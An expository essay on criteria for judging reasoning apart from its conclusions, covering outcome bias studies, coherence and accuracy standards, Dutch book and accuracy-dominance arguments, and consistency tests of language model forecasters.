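# What makes a reasoner strong: criteria for judging reasoning without relying on its conclusions

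## What it means to judge reasoning apart from its conclusions

Judging reasoning apart from its conclusions means assessing how a reasoner, which may be a person, a group or a machine, gets from information to judgments, without relying on whether those judgments are true. Patients choosing a surgeon face this task, as do governments weighing expert advice and companies deciding how far to trust an AI system's forecasts. Philosophers, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed many criteria: whether a reasoner's beliefs fit together, whether the same case gets the same judgment twice, whether confidence matches success, how beliefs respond to evidence, how easily irrelevant influences shift them, how good the stated arguments are, and how far other reasoners agree. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) argues that psychologists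 who hope to improve judgment need such criteria because they have nothing to measure until they know what good judgment is.

Careless reasoning can reach a correct conclusion, so being right in a single case doesn't show that someone reasoned well. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain set of symptoms and test results, 95 have a harmless condition and 5 have a rare disease. Two doctors see one such patient, who has the rare disease. The first takes a full history, reads the results correctly and diagnoses the harmless condition. The second ignores the results and diagnoses the rare disease after reading an article about it that morning. The second doctor is right, but giving the same diagnosis to every patient like this one would be wrong 95 times in 100. Neither doctor had any information showing that this patient was one of the 5, so the outcome cannot count for or against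 how either of them used the information they had.

### Outcome bias

People judge decisions by their results even when they have every relevant fact. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, named this tendency and ran five experiments on it. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. The gap averaged 0.70 points across all seven matched pairs of cases, even though each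 student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. Forty people rated a man's choice between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from 30 to −30. Taking the gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The ratings differed even when he turned the gamble down. Taking the sure $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

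In the last experiment, a less sensible choice could have a better outcome. Students in a class on decision making imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which is some evidence that the mystery deck is mostly black, but it makes less sense after a red one. Yet when both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

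Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure, a larger gap than in 1988. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they still showed the bias (1.71 after success, 0.96 after failure). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, whereas nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked had thought they should not. Most of the online raters were therefore following a standard they accepted, and whether to call that a bias depends on whether the standard is a good one.

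Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can fairly treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. Governments reasonably set up inquiries after space-shuttle accidents and seldom after successful flights, because a disaster raises the probability that somebody ignored a warning. Once the judge has the same information as the decision maker, the outcome is no longer useful evidence.

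### Three ways of not knowing the answer

Outcome bias affects judges who know the answer and misuse it. Other judges don't know the answer, for one of three different reasons.

Sometimes a conclusion can't be checked until later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used questions about events up to 2028 to build a set of 3,000 tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Anyone who wants to act on those forecasts must decide which model to believe years before the forecasts can be scored.

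Sometimes no later event shows whether a conclusion was right, as with most philosophical questions. Nothing that happens later will show that four years in prison was the right sentence and three the wrong one. Even the factual part of a legal judgment can be impossible to check. If a court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended on release.

Sometimes the answer exists but the judge cannot check it. A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, and the best chess programs estimate it better than any human. People can see such a program win but cannot tell whether a particular move was a mistake. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) chose chess, forecasting and legal judgments for the tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* because correctness is hard to assess in all three.

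Waiting for the outcome solves the problem with forecasts, and the results of whole games give at least a rough check on a chess program. There is no comparable check for the sentence or the philosophical question, so a criterion that works well for forecasts may have much less evidence to support it there.

### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted the standards researchers apply to judgment into two classes, correspondence and coherence. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes the definitions from Hammond's 1996 book *Human Judgment and Social Policy*. Correspondence is the empirical accuracy of judgments, whether or not anyone can justify or even describe the thinking behind them. Coherence is the internal consistency of the thinking, whether or not the judgments are accurate. Hammond added that for coherence research "no test of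 empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact", which is why coherence appeals to someone who has to judge reasoning without knowing the right answers.

Both standards become precise once beliefs carry numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Another of Baron and Hershey's cases supplies the figures. A woman has a 5% chance of a curable cancer: of 1,000 women like her, 50 have it, so a doctor who knows this and nothing more should hold a credence of 50/1,000 = 0.05. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. An X-ray detects the cancer in 40 of the 50 women who have it, so the probability of a positive result given cancer is 40/50 = 0.8. It also gives a false alarm in 20% of the other 950, which adds 190 positive results and makes 230 in all. *Bayes' rule* turns these figures into the credence the doctor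 should hold after a positive X-ray:

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / P(positive) = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

In the story, doctor and patient have agreed to treat at once only if the probability of cancer reaches 20%. Even a positive X-ray cannot raise it that far, and the X-ray is costly and carries some danger, so the doctor should not order it. The 41 participants in this experiment nevertheless rated ordering the X-ray above skipping it. On the scale from 30 to −30, they gave ordering it 11.2 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 16.8 when she did not, and they gave skipping it −9.3 and −1.0. Both decisions got lower ratings when she had cancer, which shows outcome bias, but the larger error was favoring the wrong decision. Hiding the outcome from the participants would not have corrected that error. A judge of reasoning needs a standard to replace the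 outcome, such as Bayes' rule, which can be applied without knowing whether the woman was ill.

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the outcomes. The usual measure for credences is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to something that happens and 0.3 to something that does not scores (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

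A Brier score on a single case depends on luck as much as the students' ratings did. In the bypass example, a surgeon who correctly gives each patient a 0.92 chance of survival scores 0.0064 when the patient lives and 0.8464 when the patient dies. A reckless colleague who always predicts certain survival scores 0 and 1, and so gets the better (lower) score on about 92 operations in 100. In the long run the careful surgeon averages 0.0736 against the colleague's 0.08, but scores vary so much from case to case that it takes some 180 operations for this advantage to reach twice its standard error. Long records of checkable judgments do separate skill from luck, but few reasoners have them.

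Judgments can be coherent but inaccurate, or accurate but incoherent. The simplest example in Dunwoody's *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009) is a person who gives an ordinary coin a 0.9 chance of heads and a 0.1 chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but both are wrong. Dunwoody also reports a study by Adam and Reyna in which experts estimated the risks of sexually transmitted infections. Some of their estimates were close to the facts, but the same experts made large coherence errors.

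Dunwoody refines Hammond's scheme by adding a further standard, whether a judgment helps the person who makes it to reach a goal, and by dividing coherence into two kinds. The first is agreement among a person's own judgments. The second is agreement with a norm that others accept, such as Bayes' rule, which the person may never have heard of. A judge needs only the two answers to catch the coin-tosser who gives 0.9 to heads and 0.3 to tails, but faulting the doctor's X-ray judgment also requires the right base rate and error rates, which are seldom known in real cases. Adding goals has led to confusion. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, traces how later writers stretched "correspondence" to include speed, economy of effort and even reproductive fitness, until its meaning was unclear. "Accuracy", in the plain sense of closeness to the truth, avoids this problem.

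### Constituents and indicators

A criterion for judging reasoning may be a *constituent* of good reasoning, an *indicator* that a reasoner tends to be accurate, or both. Taking account of how common a disease is seems to be a constituent, because it is part of diagnosing well. Legible handwriting could only be an indicator. If it turned out to correlate with accurate diagnosis, a hospital could sensibly use it to screen applicants, but writing legibly still wouldn't be part of diagnosing well. Writers on the subject often move from claiming that a criterion is one to claiming that it is the other, though the two claims need different support.

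Argument and clear cases can support the claim that something is a constituent of good reasoning. Beck and Jahn describe one way a formal model of rationality can gain authority, which is by capturing the pattern in verdicts people already hold firmly and extending it to cases where they have no verdict. On this account, the verdicts need their own justification, and the model's guidance is fairly weak. A case in which someone plainly reasons well while breaking the rule counts against the rule, and statistics about accuracy can't offset that.

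Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy is a constituent of good reasoning. Reliabilists hold that in a sense it is, since they explain a belief's justification by the reliability of the process that produced it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the standard objection, which imagines a person whose experiences and memories are indistinguishable from ours but come from a deceiving demon. She draws the same conclusions from them as we would, and nearly all her beliefs about the world around her are false. Unlike the careful doctor who had bad luck, she would not be vindicated even by a record of a million cases. Yet she does not seem to reason worse than we do. Those who find her reasoning faultless must conclude that good reasoning does not consist in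 getting things right. They would still be foolish to trust what she says about the world, so a judge deciding whom to believe can leave this dispute open and look only for indicators of accuracy.

To test whether a criterion is an indicator of accuracy, researchers measure it in a group of reasoners, measure the same reasoners' accuracy on questions with known answers, and check whether the two correlate. Even a strong correlation does not show that improving reasoners on the criterion will make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, but adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not make them more accurate.

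### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Every use of an indicator to judge reasoning when nobody knows the answers rests on the same inference. Reasoners who do well on the indicator are more accurate on questions with known answers, so a reasoner who also does well on it when the answers are unknown is probably accurate there too.

Organisers of expert panels have relied on a similar inference for decades. When a government wants to know how a volcano will behave or how fast the sea will rise, they ask each expert the real questions and about ten others from the same field whose answers are known or soon will be. They then give more weight to the experts who do well on those others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, compared this method with equal weighting in 49 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the checkable questions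 and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting scored higher in 42 of the studies. The score multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, which is higher when experts give narrower ranges. The advantage came from informativeness, and on statistical accuracy alone equal weighting did slightly better on average (0.54 against 0.43). Because the test questions were also checkable, a panel still has to assume that the same weights improve its answer about the volcano.

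Paleka and colleagues make a similar extrapolation across time. They measured the link between consistency and accuracy on questions that were settled between May and August 2024. They excluded forecasters who scored worse than 0.25, the score for guessing, because including them would have made the link look stronger. They hypothesize that the link also holds over longer periods.

The weakness is that questions with known answers are not a random sample, so they may differ from the questions without. Courts learn whether the defendants they release commit new crimes, but they release the ones who look safe. A measure that identifies good assessors of risk among released defendants has therefore not been tested on defendants who look dangerous. Similarly, a forecaster can do well over three months by expecting things to stay as they are, but that habit may work badly over four years.

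Testing a measure of reasoning on several kinds of checkable question can partly justify using it on uncheckable ones, provided the checkable kinds differ from one another in the same way that the uncheckable ones differ from them. For example, if a measure predicts the accuracy of forecasts equally well at one month, six months and two years, it is a modest step to assume that it also works at four years. Sentencing and philosophy don't allow this kind of test because they have no stock of settled answers to start from. The case for using a criterion there has to rest largely on the argument that meeting it is part of reasoning well.

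## Coherence among beliefs and why it might be required

Philosophers have unusually exact arguments that coherence is part of good reasoning, one about bets and another about accuracy. Each relies on a theorem that holds whatever the true answers are, so philosophers mostly dispute the assumptions that connect the theorem to real reasoners.

### What coherence requires

Full beliefs, which a person either holds or does not, are coherent if they could all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who believes that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and also believes she wrote fewer than four. Anyone can see the mistake without knowing how many she wrote.

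The requirement that beliefs be consistent is less convincing for large sets of beliefs. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Those 100 beliefs cannot all be true, but 99 of them are. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, holding all 100 earns 97 points. Giving up the belief about one ticket would remove the contradiction, but it would also lower the score to 96 unless that ticket is the winner.

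The lottery is easier to handle with credences. A reasoner can give each ticket a 0.99 chance of losing and a 0.01 chance of winning, and the 100 chances of winning add up to 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability: no credence is below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and the credence that at least one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something it implies.

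Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass this year and 0.6 that it will not. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Few people would give both answers at once, but someone asked the two questions a week apart easily could.

### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later Bruno de Finetti, defended the laws of probability by considering bets. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. Following the layout in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), the argument runs:

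1. Someone with credence p in a claim should be willing to pay p for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.
2. Someone who should pay one price for one ticket and another price for a second ticket should pay the sum of the two prices for both.
3. If credences break the laws of probability, some set of tickets at the resulting prices loses money whatever happens. If they obey the laws, no set does.
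4. It is irrational to have credences that lead to a certain loss when other credences would avoid it.

In the example, the reasoner pays 0.60 for a ticket on the bill passing and 0.60 for a ticket on its not passing, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, returning 1.00, so the reasoner loses 0.20 whether or not the bill passes. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from the reasoner for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

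The same method reveals less obvious faults. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. A bookmaker can sell him a ticket on the combined claim for 0.60 and buy one on the simpler claim from him for 0.30. Joachim is then down 0.30 and cannot win it back, because whenever the ticket he bought pays, he must pay out on the one he sold.

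In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that bookmakers cannot guarantee a profit from people whose credences obey the laws of probability. This half of the theorem matters as much as the half showing that bookmakers can guarantee a profit from people whose credences violate those laws. If they could guarantee a profit from both groups, obeying the laws would give people no advantage.

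The theorem holds, but the argument's premises about prices are open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that credences are not betting prices. People can refuse to bet, and may have good reason to if the stakes are too large to risk or too small to bother with. A person who knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which, can sensibly have a credence of 0.5 in it. If forced to post a price, this person might be wiser to choose 0 or 1, since one of them is sure to be right and 0.5 is certain to be exploitable.

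The philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out that the premise about single tickets also assumes part of what the argument is supposed to prove. If someone's credence in a proposition is p, paying p for a ticket on it is fair when their credence in the negation is 1 − p, because the possible gain and loss then balance. The reasoner in the example has a credence of 0.6 in both the proposition and its negation. At a price of x, they weigh a gain of 1 − x by 0.6 and a loss of x by 0.6, so the fair price is 0.50. The two tickets would then cost 1.00 and pay 1.00, so a reasoner who used both credences to set prices would lose nothing.

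Someone who would accept either of two bets alone does not have to accept both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either bet, but taking both could mean walking home. The reasoner with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 has a simpler reason to refuse the pair, since it is easy to see that the two tickets together are worth exactly 1.00. Refusing them prevents the loss but does not change the credences.

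Incoherence can also bring a guaranteed gain. If a careless bookmaker buys both bets from the reasoner instead of selling them, the reasoner collects 1.20 and pays out 1.00. Alan Hájek, who raised this objection, also answered it by assuming that people accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner would then accept the careless bookmaker's offer too, and only the incoherent one would be open to a guaranteed loss.

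Many defenders of the Dutch book argument treat the guaranteed loss as a sign of a deeper fault. Someone who would pay 1.20 for two tickets that together guarantee 1.00, but only 1.00 for a guaranteed 1.00, has put two values on the same thing. Ramsey made a similar point when he wrote that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented. This reading answers the objection that people can refuse to bet. But the fault still lies in credences combined with a way of valuing options, and a forecaster who reports probabilities without acting on them may have no way of valuing options.

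### The accuracy-dominance argument

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) defended coherence without appealing to bets. Joyce argued that people should want their credences to be accurate, and that a credence is more accurate the higher it is in a true claim or the lower it is in a false one. Squared error is one way to measure inaccuracy. The table adds up the squared errors on both claims about the bill, which gives twice the Brier score.

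| Credence that the bill passes | Credence that it does not | Error if it passes | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the bill passes, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the error is the same if it fails. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.50 either way. The reasoner can therefore know, without any information about the bill, that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate. Philosophers say that the second pair *dominates* the first.

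A graph shows why this happens. The two credences are plotted as a point, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The summed squared error is the squared distance from the reasoner's point to the actual outcome. The point on the line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and by Pythagoras' theorem it is closer to both ends. Moving to it reduces the summed squared error by 0.02 whichever outcome occurs, which is the squared distance between the two points. Joyce gives a less symmetrical case, with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 reduces the mean squared error from 0.10 to 0.09 if the claim is true, and from 0.50 to 0.49 if it is false.

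Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result. For any finite list of claims, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. Their proof works for squared error and every other *proper* scoring rule, which means a continuous rule on which people expect their best score only if they report the credence they actually have. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. With plain distance from the truth instead, the same person would expect an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, so plain distance is not proper. The argument for coherence fails on that measure, because credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have errors that add up to 1, and switching to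 0.5 and 0.5 leaves the total unchanged.

Predd and colleagues also assumed that the total score is the sum of the scores on separate claims. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scoring rules that are not sums of this kind.

The accuracy argument avoids the trouble with betting prices but has other difficulties. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The natural correction is 0.7 and 0.3. Those credences do not dominate the original pair, which would require a lower error however the coin lands. If it lands tails, their total squared error is 0.98, compared with 0.65 for the original pair. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 do dominate it, but they contradict what the person knows about heads.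 Since the chance of tails must be 0.3, the mistake is plainly the 0.6, but the theorem guarantees only that a better set of credences exists and does not identify which credence to change.

The theorem also compares a reasoner only with an improved version of the same reasoner. In the table, the incoherent pair (0.6, 0.6) is far more accurate than the coherent pair (0.3, 0.7) if the bill passes. So a judge comparing two people cannot infer from the theorem that the coherent one is more accurate.

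### Coherent reasoners who are badly wrong

A dogmatist who gives every doctrine of a sect a credence of 1, and its negation 0, can be coherent. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this person, and no other credences are certain to be more accurate. But if a doctrine is false, the squared errors for it and its negation add up to 2, the worst possible score. Evidence won't correct the mistake, because under Bayes' rule a claim with a credence of 1 keeps it after any evidence to which the dogmatist gave a credence above 0.

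A conspiracy theorist can obey the laws of probability and still dismiss an official inquiry. Suppose one has a credence of 0.95 that the authorities faked a moon landing, and an inquiry then finds no evidence of fakery. The theorist thinks the inquiry was 98% likely to report this if the landing was real, and also 98% likely if it was fake, because the plotters would control the inquiry. By Bayes' rule, the new credence is 0.98 × 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.95, the same as before. The fault must be in the initial 0.95 or in the assumption about the inquiry, and finding it takes knowledge of how governments and inquiries work.

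A defender of coherence could answer that obeying the laws of probability is too weak a test. Detectives who say that a story hangs together mean that each part makes the other parts more likely. Epistemologists have proposed many measures of this mutual support, which they also call coherence, hoping that sets of beliefs with more of it are more likely to be true.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An impossibility result for coherence rankings*, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true. This holds even under favorable conditions, in which each claim comes from a separate witness who is more likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. The witnesses are independent and equally reliable, and the two stories are equally likely to be entirely true before anyone reports them.

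For a story made of three claims, write a₀ for the initial probability that none of them is false, a₁ for the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a false claim divided by the chance that a witness reports a true one. After all three reports, the probability that the whole story is true is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

A low x means good witnesses. Two invented stories show how the quality of the witnesses affects the comparison.

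| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability of truth if x = 0.1 | Probability of truth if x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Story B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

Story B is more likely to be true if the witnesses are reliable, and story A is more likely if they are not. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims are related to one another, so it has to rank the two stories the same way whoever reports them, and that ranking will be wrong for some witnesses.

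Erik Olsson proved a separate impossibility result with different assumptions. In his model, the story's initial probability can vary, and each witness either knows the truth or guesses, but the judge cannot tell which. Suppose that two witnesses independently name the same culprit, and that a guesser's chance of naming a person equals that person's initial probability of guilt. If each witness has a 0.5 chance of knowing the truth, their agreement raises a suspect's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.93, but from 0.5 to only 0.90. If each has only a 0.1 chance, the probabilities after agreement are 0.33 and 0.60, so the suspect with the higher initial probability is now the more likely culprit.

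In all these cases, agreement still made the story more probable than it was at first. The proofs show that no measure can always rank stories correctly, but a measure could still usually be right in some field. The proofs also assume that witnesses are independent, which seriously limits their use in judging a single reasoner. The conspiracy theorist's beliefs about the landing, the inquiry and the press support one another well, but they may all come from one mistaken idea.

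### Incoherent reasoners who do well

An incoherent reasoner can be closer to the truth than a coherent one. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, compare two people's views on the cause of AIDS. One is 99% sure that HIV is not the cause and gives a 1% chance that it is. The other is 99.9% sure that HIV is the cause and gives a 1% chance that it is not. Only the first person is coherent, because the second's credences add up to 1.009 instead of 1. Yet the second is far closer to the truth and would support the right treatment. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the first person's. This delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

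The example is consistent with the accuracy theorem, because credences of 0.9945 and 0.0055 are coherent and would be more accurate still. But the gain would be tiny compared with the difference in accuracy between the two people, and a judge who ranked them by coherence alone would choose the wrong one.

Arkes and colleagues also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people in practice. The textbook harm is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and so could keep paying forever. Their search produced 107 articles, none of which showed a person whom others continually exploited in this way. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only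 one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets that broke the same rule Joachim broke.

Another search covered preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, four tested whether this cost anyone money. In one experiment, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of trading against someone who exploited them. In another, they fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Arkes and colleagues conclude that people learn quickly to avoid such losses. But people had to lose money before they learned, so the experiments also confirm that incoherence is costly when someone exploits it.

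Arkes and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that incoherence is harmless. Most of the articles never measured harm, and researchers who found none may have had trouble publishing. Money pumps also concern preferences, so their absence is little evidence about whether incoherent credences are inaccurate. Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study on that question, and it found no correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy.

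Some apparent incoherence disappears once the judge understands the question as the reasoner did. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest declines the last apple but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest follows the same rule in both cases, which is not to take the last piece of fruit. A judge who misses that rule sees only that adding an option reversed the guest's preference between an apple and nothing.

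Full coherence may also be impossible for anyone to achieve. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 in all. Checking every pair for contradictions would require 4,498,500 comparisons. At one second each, that would take about 156 eight-hour working days (their figure of more than six years is a mistake). Checking pairs would still miss contradictions like the one in the lottery, which appear only when many beliefs are considered together.

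### Coherence for limited reasoners

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona reply that reasoners who cannot be fully coherent still have reason to get closer to it. Their argument extends the accuracy theorem. By many measures of accuracy, moving credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set makes them more accurate whatever is true, even if the move stops partway. Going halfway from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.55, 0.55), which lowers the summed squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 and the possible loss to a bookmaker from 0.20 to 0.10. On this view incoherence is a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it.

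Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, accepts these results but doubts that limited reasoners should be as coherent as they can. The results compare sets of credences, but people cannot simply swap one set for another. They have to choose procedures for forming judgments, and a procedure that makes their judgments more coherent may also make them less accurate.

Thorstad's first example is a choice between cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, Car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and Car C costs $17,800 and has one. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car will never have circular preferences, but will put up with almost any danger to save a few dollars. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and then looks at safety. This buyer prefers A to B and B to C, but chooses C over A because the difference is $1,200, so the preferences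 are circular. The same can happen with judgments of fact. People who compare cities by the most reliable sign of size, and move on to the next sign when the difference is small, may conclude that city A is larger than city B, B larger than C, and C larger than A.

These examples make it plausible that some accurate procedures produce more incoherence than cruder ones. Thorstad does not measure how accurate the procedures are, and says the tradeoff occurs often but not always. Even the possibility makes an occasional contradiction hard for a judge to interpret, because it might come from a careless reasoner or from one who pays attention to more of the evidence.

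Another way to relax coherence is to limit the bookmaker. The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including theorems not yet proved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more realistic criterion, *logical induction*, for reasoners who are still working out what follows from what. They treat a reasoner's credences as the prices of tickets on mathematical statements, in a market that opens every day. The traders are computer programs, and the time they take to choose each day's trades may grow only moderately as the days go by. Another program keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles which tickets pay. A reasoner satisfies the criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

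A reasoner who kept pricing new statements and their negations at 0.60 each would fail the criterion, because a simple program could sell the reasoner both tickets every day and make 0.20 on each pair. A reasoner who made this mistake for only a week could pass, and so could one whose contradictions were too well hidden for any efficient program to find. Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that satisfies the criterion but is far too slow to use. They also proved that the credences of any reasoner who satisfies the criterion become coherent in the limit.

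The criterion applies only to the long run. Changing a reasoner's credences on any finite number of days does not affect whether the reasoner satisfies it, so no record of actual answers, however long or contradictory, can prove that a reasoner fails.

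## How coherence is measured and whether it predicts accuracy

A judge cannot inspect all of a reasoner's beliefs, but can check whether some of them are consistent with one another. Fluri and colleagues set out a method for doing this with AI systems in 2023. The tester asks the model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester cannot tell which.

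### Building a test

Paleka and colleagues automated the method for forecasts. They collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used 1,000 from a larger set that they had a language model write from news articles. A model then combined these questions into related groups. In one of their examples, the questions are whether the United States will pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then, and whether both will happen.

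Pairing questions at random produces absurd ones, such as how much SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A model therefore rated 2,000 possible pairings for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each kind of check. Another model looked for faulty groups of questions, which can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. This happens, for example, when the fine print of a "negated" question doesn't quite negate the original.

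The tester then asks each question in a separate session, so that the forecaster cannot see the related questions and make the answers match. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. When they asked about one event at a time, the answers often contradicted one another, but the contradictions almost vanished when they listed all 14 in a single request. Separate sessions are also closer to ordinary use, in which different people ask different questions.

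### Putting a number on the misfit

Few reasoners give perfectly coherent answers, so a test needs to measure how incoherent the answers are. For example, the forecaster from the previous section gives a probability of 0.6 to a bill passing and 0.6 to it not passing.

Andrews and Sarkar measure the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the forecaster when the stakes add up to no more than 1. The limit is necessary because a bettor who could guarantee any profit could otherwise multiply it forever. Here the best plan is to sell the forecaster half a ticket on each claim. The forecaster pays 0.30 for each half, or 0.60 in total, and exactly one of them pays out 0.50. The bettor keeps 0.10 whatever happens to the bill. In general, the measure is

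max over stakes b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if that claim is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. A negative stake means selling a ticket instead of buying one. The result also has a meaning that does not involve betting. It equals the largest change that any single credence needs when someone repairs the whole set in the way that keeps this largest change as small as possible. Repairing (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) changes each credence by 0.10.

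The same calculation works for larger sets. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in the range just below zero, 0.3833 for the range just above zero, and 0.8167 for either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 0.0111 for certain.

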